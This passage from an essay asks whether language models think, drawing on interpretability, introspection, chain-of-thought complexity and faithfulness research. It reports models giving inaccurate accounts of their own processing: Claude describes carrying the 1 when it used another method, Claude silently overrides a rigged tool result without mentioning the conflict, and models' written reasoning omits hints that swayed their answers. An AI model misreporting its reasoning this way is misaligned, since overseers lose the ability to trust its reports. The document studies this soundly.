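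Hanna and colleagues looked for such parts in five models, using five formal tasks and five functional ones. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task by itself, generally no more than 5 per cent of the whole. One task might be to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". To test a proposed circuit, the researchers replace the activity in the rest of the network with activity from a different sentence, such as one that begins "The key on the cabinet". If the model still produces "are", the circuit is sufficient for the task.

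The formal and functional circuits had little overlap, as one would expect if models were organised like brains. But the formal circuits also had little overlap with one another, so the researchers did not find a single language network. When they tried each circuit on the other tasks, however, both formal and functional circuits did better on tasks of their own kind. These models therefore show some division between grammar and other abilities, though a less clear one than Fedorenko and colleagues describe in people. Mahowald and colleagues suspect that models would benefit from a clearer division, but they accept that a system without one could in principle behave in the same way.

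## What happens inside a model before it writes

Whether a language model's sentences express thoughts in the causal sense depends on its internal states, which researchers can examine directly. They can record the numbers the model computes before it produces a token, change some of them, and see what it writes instead.

### When an internal state represents something

A thought has to be about something, so the first question is whether any state inside a model is about anything. Millière and Buckner give two conditions for representation that most naturalistic theories share. The state must reliably carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information to guide what it does.

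These conditions don't explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose flies activate a certain nerve cell in a frog, and bees sometimes activate it too. If the cell represented whatever activates it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many theories therefore add that the cell has a function. Evolution kept it because it helped frogs catch flies, so its response to a bee is an error. Training could similarly give functions to states in a language model.

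A simple case is whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell singular from plural subjects using only the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. To find out, the researchers erase the information about number and leave the rest alone. If the model starts writing verbs that don't agree with their subjects, it was using the information. To test whether the model can misrepresent a subject, they find a singular subject after which it wrongly writes "are". If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and changing the internal state to singular makes the model write "is", the model had probably misrepresented the subject.

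Millière and Buckner find converging evidence that models represent grammar. It is harder to show that a model represents Texas, because training to predict words doesn't obviously give any internal state the function of keeping track of a place. They cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can give one that function.

A calculator arguably passes these tests too. When it adds 36 and 59 column by column, one circuit registers the 1 to carry. The calculator uses this state, and switching it off would change the answer from 95 to 85. The state can also be wrong, since engineers gave the circuit a job it can fail to do. The circuit's function comes from the engineers' intentions, whereas nobody decided what each state in a trained network should stand for. A larger difference may be what a model's states are about and how many things it can do with them.

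### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for such states in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in for part of the network, built from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced how these features influenced one another as the model answered a prompt. Since this showed only how the stand-in worked, they checked their findings by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself.

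Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answered "Austin". Researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", so the answer wasn't only memorised. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the two steps don't fully explain the original answer. But the middle step still distinguishes Claude from a machine like Blockhead, which only looks up stored replies and has no such step to replace.

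The researchers also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the features Claude used for smallness, and many of those it used for opposites, were the same in all three languages. Claude used separate features for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. English was still something of a default, because the shared features influenced English words more directly.

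Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even in those examples, the method captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their results show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92. Another set computed only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together these gave 95. Like many people, Claude had memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, but the method schools teach doesn't include the estimate.

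The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the features behind "95" in this conversation, they found the same estimate and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its parameters until the answers were correct.

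Claude got the right answer but gave a wrong account of how it got there, so a model's description of its own processing is weak evidence of what the model did. The wrong account doesn't show that Claude wasn't thinking, because people also make up explanations of their own behaviour, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977.

The case doesn't settle the comparison with a calculator either. Claude didn't add column by column, but an engineer could build a calculator that combines an estimate with a last digit, and few people would say that it thinks. It matters more that Claude used the same features where nobody had asked for a sum. In a list of scientific references, one entry cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes are numbered from 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and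 9 was active as Claude predicted that year. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998.

Rapaport's complaint about the pocket calculator Cal was that its calculating had no other abilities to connect with, whereas Claude's addition clearly has them. Claude also has to recognise when a situation calls for addition, which a calculator's user does for it. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how Claude does this.

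### Whether models can report their own states

Conversation alone can't show whether a model is reporting an internal state or making something up. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put known states into Claude and asked about them. In one trial, Lindsey recorded Claude's activity on text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference to Claude's activity during a new conversation. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 said that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It said so before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the answer. With the best settings, this succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

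Detecting an injected concept seems to be easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. One, a Qwen model, named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of those guesses were "apple". If the model could partly identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

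Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection in a strong sense. In some trials they injected nothing and used only the wording of the prompt to push a model towards a concept. The four models they tested still often reported an injection, so the models may have been detecting anything unusual rather than injections specifically. Even perfect detection wouldn't prove such introspection, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high and be right every time without representing its own state.

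*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a mechanism in an open model, Gemma 3 27B, that somewhat resembles this rule but is more complicated. Certain features respond to the disturbance and suppress other features, which would otherwise make the model answer "No". After pretraining alone, the model claimed to detect injections about equally often whether or not there were any. In another open model, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Training on the preferred responses alone didn't produce it.

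A model's denials are unreliable too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, while its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting one. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent.

Models may still have some advantage in describing themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict another model's.

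### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude writes one token at a time, but features for the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed earlier words in the line as well as the last one. The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied.

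Smaller models often seem not to plan in this way. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the same task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen-3 models planned better on other tasks as they got larger. They planned little when writing couplets, yet the larger ones rhymed more than half the time, so a good rhyme alone does not show that a model planned it.

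A probe may be able to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state, but *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts that state as causally active only if replacing it redirects the model to another rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for an active plan at the line break in small open models, using 8,640 generated lines, and found none. It describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is hundreds of times larger than these models and the tools might have missed a plan.

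### Putting internal activity into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for words that a model is disposed to say, even if it never does. For each token in the vocabulary, they identified the internal activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. They could then list the words that best matched the model's internal activity at any moment.

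In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word for 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the list in successively later layers.

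A lot of processing didn't depend on these states. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers compare this to the difference between what people can report and what their brains do automatically, but take no position on whether the model feels anything.

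Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to turn a model's internal states into sentences. They trained one copy of the model to describe a state in English and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. They rewarded a description more when the rebuilt state matched the original more closely.

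Researchers repeated the carrot poem with Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, then changed Claude's activity using the difference between the states rebuilt from the two descriptions. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". These edits worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

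In another case, Claude used a calculation tool on a problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate tracing method supported this. However, the descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations from text that Claude never read, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust recurring themes more than specific claims.

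### Whether this fits the translation view

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that Claude turns words into lists of numbers and then back into words, and that the numbers "encode Claude's thoughts". This description is close to the translation view. The experiments give that view some support, because concepts such as Texas and "rabbit" are active before the model writes anything that depends on them. The features that several languages share also resemble Fodor's inner code, which isn't English or any other public language.

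But the expression view also allows that something comes before the words. Vygotsky only denied that it is already a complete thought. At the line break, Claude had a candidate for the last word and perhaps a rough theme, but the experiment doesn't show that it had the whole line. A description in full sentences doesn't show this either, because the sentences come from a model trained to write them.

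It is also unclear how far these states are independent of language. The researchers who found "spider" describe such states as unspoken words, which makes them sound more like silent speech than like Locke's ideas. But the researchers looked for states that match tokens, so they could hardly have found anything else. The translation view fits best where the model works out one or two intermediate steps before it answers. These experiments don't test whether a longer argument exists in the model before the model writes it down.

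### A claimed proof that models cannot think

In *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, Jahrens and Martinetz (2025) imagine asking a chatbot to choose rock, paper or scissors and keep its choice secret. The chatbot says it has chosen. If it has, something inside it should already make one answer much more likely than the others. Jahrens and Martinetz define a thought as hidden information that influences a model's output probabilities and is not a deterministic function of the observable input. The second condition is meant to exclude reflexes, habits and character traits.

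Their proof uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much the internal state reveals about the output to someone who already knows the text so far:

I(State; Output | Text) = H(Output | Text) − H(Output | State, Text)

Here H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose a woman has secretly chosen rock. Someone who has only heard the conversation may think all three choices equally likely, which is an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Someone who could also read her mind would have no uncertainty, so her hidden state carries about 1.58 bits that the conversation does not. In a language model, the text completely determines the internal state, so the state adds no information once the text is known. The result is therefore always zero, and by this definition no such model has thoughts.

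Jahrens and Martinetz also argue that training teaches a model to predict what people in general would say next, so the model should spread its probability over all three choices. They illustrate this with ChatGPT-4, which said it had chosen and then named different choices when they reran the conversation from the same point. This is good evidence that its claim to have chosen was false, like Claude's claim to have carried the 1.

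Nothing found in Anthropic's experiments meets the definition of a thought. "Texas", "rabbit" and "spider" fail because they all follow from the prompt. In another experiment, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was active just before it answered, and replacing it with "rugby" changed the answer. But that doesn't show Claude had chosen a sport any earlier, and its state still followed from the text.

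The proof is valid, but the definition excludes too much. A woman who knows her geography will get from Dallas to Texas to Austin every time someone asks her for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Her steps follow from the question and what she already knows, as Claude's follow from the prompt and its parameters, yet she is surely thinking. The measure also leaves out the work of getting from the text to the model's internal state. The prime factors of 1,591 add no information to the number, but finding them takes effort, and that effort is a large part of what people mean by thinking.

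To fix the problem, Jahrens and Martinetz propose giving the model a random input at the start of each conversation and training it to make choices consistent with that input. This might let it keep a secret choice, though working out a capital city doesn't seem to need randomness. They accept that a model can also record its choice in a chain of thought that the user doesn't see. The limit they identified applies to making arbitrary choices silently, which is a small part of thinking.

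### Why decodable structure is not yet thought

A successful probe shows only that a model's internal state carries information that can be decoded. Scientists can decode past rainfall from tree rings, but trees don't think about rain. Singh and colleagues make the same point about introspection, arguing that a state isn't about another state merely because the two vary together. Interventions are better evidence, since they show that the model uses the information. But the carry circuit in a calculator would pass that test too, and most people wouldn't call its state a thought.

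A thought can also contribute to many different conclusions. Someone who thinks a letter comes from France can infer that it is probably in French and was sent from Europe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested for something similar by replacing a model's representation of "France" with that of "China" during prompts about capitals, languages and continents. The same swap changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

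The state for France could plausibly be part of a thought on Fodor's undemanding account of belief. Searle would reply that researchers have found more symbols and are supplying the meaning themselves. Someone who believes thought requires felt experience would also be unconvinced, because none of these experiments tests for it.

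## Whether the written reasoning does the thinking

Claude identified Texas as the state containing Dallas, and then Austin as its capital, without writing anything down, but this required only one intermediate step. On harder problems, models usually write a chain of thought before they answer. This text might report a result the model has already reached, as the translation view would suggest, or writing it might be how the model reaches the result.

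Computer scientists can partly answer this question without examining any particular model. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from stacked layers of attention, and some problems seem too long for a transformer to solve in a single pass. Millière and Buckner mention that researchers can learn about such mathematical limits before anyone trains the model.

### Answering at once and writing first

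A transformer can do an enormous number of calculations at once, but only a limited number one after another. Each layer needs the output of the layer below before it can run. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so a longer problem increases the work done in each layer but not the number of layers.

Complexity theorists call the matching class of problems TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it, where depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The circuits may get wider as the input gets longer, but the number of gates must not grow faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰ because a circuit can do most of the steps in parallel.

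Earlier researchers had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that when a transformer first writes some tokens and reads them back, the problems it can solve depend on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length, *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
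|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that a computer can solve with about log *n* of working memory |
| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, but nothing that takes a computer much more than *n*² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, is enough for much ordinary computing, including solving systems of linear equations.

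The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps. It has no tape, so it has to reconstruct what the tape would contain. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the transformer adds up all the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, looks for the last step at which the machine was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

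These results are about idealised transformers, whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The positive results also require attention that ignores the current token and divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects, and a slightly more flexible way of rescaling vectors than usual. More importantly, the results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many steps would probably be impractical.

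### Five objects and a long series of swaps

One task that separates the two ways of answering, used in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), starts with five objects in places A to E. The prompt lists a series of swaps, and the model has to say where everything ends up. A model that writes the full order after each swap would produce something like this:

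| Swap | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | book | coin | die | egg |
| A and B | book | apple | coin | die | egg |
| B and E | book | egg | coin | die | apple |
| C and E | book | egg | apple | die | coin |
| A and C | apple | egg | book | die | coin |
| B and D | apple | die | book | egg | coin |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, but no line is harder to work out than the first.

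To answer directly, the model has to combine all the swaps internally. It can save time by combining the first and second swaps while it combines the third and fourth, and so on, then combining those results in pairs until one is left. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can perform.

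A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, no matter how long the list is. Nobody has found one, and most complexity theorists assume that none exists. Formally, they assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The five-object problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so if it were in TC⁰, everything else in NC¹ would be too. The assumption is still unproved, and in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta described it as an open question whether TC⁰ contains even every problem solvable in polynomial time.

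Under the theory, a current model might still manage a thousand swaps without writing anything out, because ten rounds might fit into its layers. But a trained network may not discover this shortcut. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to combine long series of rearrangements of five objects. The models that wrote out the running order solved the task, while those that answered directly mostly scored about 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among five possibilities.

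The first group did better because it used each written result to work out the next. The written orders could also have helped by giving it more to learn from, so the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate orders without letting them read those orders back. These networks also failed.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved without relying on unproven assumptions that longer chains can solve more problems. Some transformer allowed to write about *n*^1.01 tokens can solve a problem that no transformer limited to about *n* tokens can solve. They started from a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. Computers and transformers can simulate each other with limited overhead, so transformers that write about *n*⁹ tokens can solve more problems than those that write about *n*.

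They then supposed that the small increase from *n* to *n*^1.01 gained nothing. By adding blank symbols to the inputs, they showed that each later small increase would gain nothing either. Enough small increases reach *n*⁹, so going from *n* to *n*⁹ would also gain nothing, which contradicts the first result.

A transformer that answers at once can do no more than one that may write *n* tokens first. So some problems require writing, whether or not the unproved assumption about TC⁰ is true. The assumption is needed only to show that particular problems, such as the swaps, are among them.

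### How far this resembles speaking

Merleau-Ponty wrote that speech accomplishes thought instead of translating it. A model following a very long list of swaps seems to fit that description. If the usual assumption is right, the model can't work out the final order in a single pass, so that order can't be present in the model when it starts writing. The written chain as a whole therefore doesn't translate a thought the model already had.

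The view that language expresses thought still fits each line of the written reasoning. The model works out the next order internally and then writes it down, much as it worked out "Texas" before answering "Austin". How much of the thinking happens in the text therefore depends on how much a model can do between one token and the next.

The wording also matters much less here than in Merleau-Ponty's account, which concerns people who find out what they mean by putting it into words. A model that tracks swaps has no vague idea to make definite, and it could write "2, 1, 3, 4, 5" or an invented code instead of the objects' names. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Levy and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a chain of thought may be best seen as an "externalized computational state" rather than a way to communicate information.

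Someone who holds the calculator argument will welcome that phrase, and the swap table does consist of stored intermediate results. But a person who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper also relies on written intermediate results, and few people would conclude that she wasn't thinking. The theorems show that solving some problems requires a place to store results. They apply equally to a Turing machine running a payroll program, so they can't show that using such a place is thinking.

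### Reasons that leave out the hint

Whether a chain of thought influences the answer is a separate question from whether it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if its description is accurate. The swap table can be both influential and faithful. Claude's explanation that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was neither, because Claude had already given the answer and had used a different method to reach it.

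Much of the early evidence about faithfulness came from experiments in which researchers put a hint towards a particular answer in the prompt, then checked whether the model followed it and whether its written reasoning mentioned doing so. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models wrote plausible explanations for answers influenced by a bias in the prompt, without mentioning the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason, whose written reasoning mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026).

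Those experiments tested models that are now old, but they refuted the idea that a chain of thought necessarily records everything that led to the answer. They didn't show that the written steps had no effect on the answer. A juror may be swayed by a defendant's accent without realising it and explain her verdict entirely in terms of the evidence. Her explanation is incomplete, but considering the evidence may still have helped her decide.

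Later methods don't need a planted hint. *Position* (2026) describes one that assumes the model's stated reasons are true and tests what they imply. Suppose a model recommends a flat and gives its closeness to a station as the deciding reason. Researchers can change the prompt to put the flat five miles from the station and ask again. If the model still recommends the flat with nothing else in its favour, its stated reasoning was probably not faithful.

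Another method changes the model instead of the prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers can make a model unlearn the knowledge behind one of its written steps. For example, if one step is that Dallas is in Texas, and the model gives the same answer after unlearning that fact, the answer probably didn't depend on it.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across several models and sets of problems. It did find that models tended to be less certain of an answer when the answer depended on written steps whose content didn't support it, with correlations between 0.483 and 0.883. This suggests that text can influence an answer in ways its meaning doesn't explain.

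Sometimes a model has settled on an answer long before it stops writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Boppana and colleagues, who in 2026 called such text "performative". The translation view fits these cases fairly well, since the text comes after the result. The same paper cites two 2025 studies which found that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model can't do well without it. The theory would predict roughly this. If a problem is too long for one pass, the intermediate results have to be in the text, though they don't have to be in plain English.

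### Changing one step

Jia and Mu tested whether a model's written steps influence its answers. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. If the model then gave a wrong answer, it had probably followed the altered step. They produced 21,238 such continuations with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

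| Type of question | Correct answers before any change | Wrong answers after one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often an altered step misled it. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answers depend on its chain of thought mainly when the problems are hard. They found the same trend in a small Llama model. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason was less easily misled on easy and hard questions alike, so such training may teach models to check what they have written.

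When a model ignored the altered step, it either noticed the mistake and said so or silently carried on with the correct reasoning. It is uncertain how often each happened, because silent recovery made up anywhere from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent of the cases in which the altered step hadn't misled the model, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave to the model that sorted the results. The rates of wrong answers in the table don't have this problem, and two human annotators agreed on all 500 cases they checked for them.

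"Decorative" is probably too strong a word for the written reasoning on the easy problems. The model can still see the question and the earlier steps, so it can work out the altered step again. Similarly, an accountant who corrects a figure that somebody changed in her notes, and then reaches the right total, may still have needed the notes.

The results for hard questions have another possible explanation. Among the general-knowledge subjects, altered steps misled the model in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts. Recalling a fact doesn't require a long calculation. The model may have had no confident answer of its own and followed the altered text. That shows that the text influenced the answer, but not that the model had been using its own text to work the answer out.

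Arithmetic gives clearer evidence. When Jia and Mu changed a number in problems from the hard set that required several steps of arithmetic, the model went wrong in 64.5 per cent of cases. Changes to the wording misled it in no more than 24.2 per cent on the same kind of problem. This comparison suggests that the kind of change can matter a great deal as well as difficulty, although Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation in their results to difficulty. It makes sense that a wrong number would do more damage, because the next step depends on it.

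### Dots and wrong examples

If a chain of thought helps only by giving a model more computation, meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots written before the answer, might work as well as words. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this idea and refers to "hidden computation" in its subtitle.

Dots could help in principle, because each one adds another position at which the network computes a vector, and later positions can read that vector through attention. Suppose the task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of 20 add up to zero. A suitable network could check different trios, out of 1,140 possible ones, at different dots and then use the results when it answers, without any of this work appearing in the text.

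But dots can't replace the swap table if the usual assumption about TC⁰ is right. Every dot looks the same, so reading one back gives the model no information about the current order. The vectors behind the dots do contain information, but they pass through the same fixed number of layers as everything else. Adding dots, like making the prompt longer, therefore lets the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Writing down the current order does allow more steps in sequence, because the model starts the next token from the first layer with that result already available.

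A model may also be able to use dots without having learned how. In a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model prompted to write only dots before its answer did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues think their theory explains this result, but the model may also have had no practice in using dots.

If a network did learn to solve problems with dots, any thinking it did would take place entirely in its internal states. The dots would be like the "um" of someone who needs a moment to work something out. This would count against any version of the expression view on which a language model thinks only through what its words mean, but not against the weak form, which says only that some thoughts need words.

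Flawed reasoning can help too. Researchers often show a model a few worked examples before giving it a problem. Li and colleagues cite two 2022 studies in which such examples improved performance even though their steps were incorrect. Li and colleagues suggest that the form of a chain of thought may matter at least as much as its content.

This evidence is easy to overstate, because the incorrect steps were in the examples, while the model wrote its own steps for the new problem. An example with bad arithmetic can still show that the number of days has to be worked out before the amount of birdseed. A pupil could learn how to set out a calculation from a page full of errors and then calculate correctly. In the swap task, by contrast, the content of the model's own text is essential. If the model puts the egg in the wrong place on line three, the mistake will carry through to the end unless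 the model notices it or happens to make another mistake that cancels it out.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Choosing a token discards information. A model might give "add" a probability of 60 per cent and "multiply" 40 per cent, but once it writes "add", the text doesn't show that "multiply" was nearly as likely. Several groups have therefore tried to let models reason without choosing words. Some feed the model's internal state back in as the next input. Others feed back a mixture of tokens, a method known as soft thinking, which Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*.

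The mixture is a weighted average. If *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i* and *eᵢ* is the vector that the model normally uses for that token, the next input is

*p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + *p*₃*e*₃ + …

In the example above, that would be 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". The model repeats this step until its most likely token is the one that ends the reasoning, then writes its answer in ordinary words. Supporters hoped this method would let the model explore several lines of reasoning at once. They were partly inspired by evidence from brain research that much human reasoning doesn't depend on language.

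Wu and colleagues compared soft thinking with ordinary written reasoning on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Mixtures of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 72.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 79.21 |

The mixtures did worse with all three models. To find out why, the researchers compared a model's next prediction from a mixture with its predictions from each of the two likeliest tokens alone. The prediction from the mixture nearly matched the one from the likeliest token. When they traced two options through the layers, both were present at first, but the weaker one soon faded. In effect, the model was always using only the likeliest token, which tends to produce repetitive reasoning that explores few alternatives. When the researchers added some randomness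 to the mixtures, the models did better than with ordinary tokens.

These models had learned to reason by writing one word after another, so unsurprisingly they treated a mixture much like a single word. The result is weak evidence about models that learn to reason in vectors from the start. Hao and colleagues proposed such a system, Coconut, in 2024 and suggested that it could keep several possibilities open at once.

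The mixtures are still made of word vectors, so a model that uses them hasn't entirely stopped using language. Feeding back an internal state moves further from language. If a model could follow a long list of swaps that way, it would be doing the same work as a written chain without using words. The theorems would still explain why the model had to pass on each result before working out the next, but they give no reason for the results to be in a human language.

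## Whether a model draws inferences or only associates

A model can get from one state to the next without reasoning, whether it passes on its results as words or as vectors. A woman who smells smoke and concludes that something is burning makes an inference, because the smoke supports her conclusion. If she hears "salt" and thinks of pepper, she is only associating two things she has often met together. Floridi and co-authors (2025) hold that a language model gets from "smoke" to "fire" by association, because the words often occur together.

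Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, give an argument against model thought that needs no comparison with calculators:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The premises seem to contradict each other, but both can be true if ChatGPT doesn't think. If it did think, it would have to be both rational and not rational, which is impossible.

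As Gottlieb and colleagues report the argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or at least confirm the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang claim only that the first premise is generally true, which allows for the systematic mistakes that psychologists have found in people. To support it, they imagine something that never responds correctly to its evidence. They think it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one.

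The second premise depends on what ChatGPT's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that any beliefs it reasons from would be about which tokens tend to follow which. The belief that "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is" is about words, so it differs from the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which is about a city. Philosophers call confusing a word with the thing it names a use-mention fallacy. An example is concluding that the city of Paris has five letters because its name does.

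But facts about words can be good evidence about things. A historian can work out where a demolished bridge stood from how old letters mention it. If nearly every text puts "Paris" after "the capital of France is", that is evidence that Paris is the capital, because people who write about capitals mostly know them. By Stoljar and Zhang's definition, the inference could then be correct. They could answer that the model would also need some belief about the people who wrote the texts, but they would have to explain why it couldn't have one. The claim that all its beliefs concern tokens also comes close to the redescription fallacy.

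Stoljar and Zhang allow that the model's conclusions might be about tokens too. Its inferences could then be correct, but Stoljar and Zhang regard this as little comfort to anyone who believes that models think. It does seem to damage their second premise, since a system that mostly draws correct conclusions about tokens is rational by their definition and would be a thinker, though only about tokens.

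### Bad inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the first premise. Anything irrational makes incorrect inferences, and making an inference, even an incorrect one, is a way of thinking. So an irrational model would be thinking. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's homework still concludes that the pupil made an inference, though a bad one.

They check this against three theories of inference:

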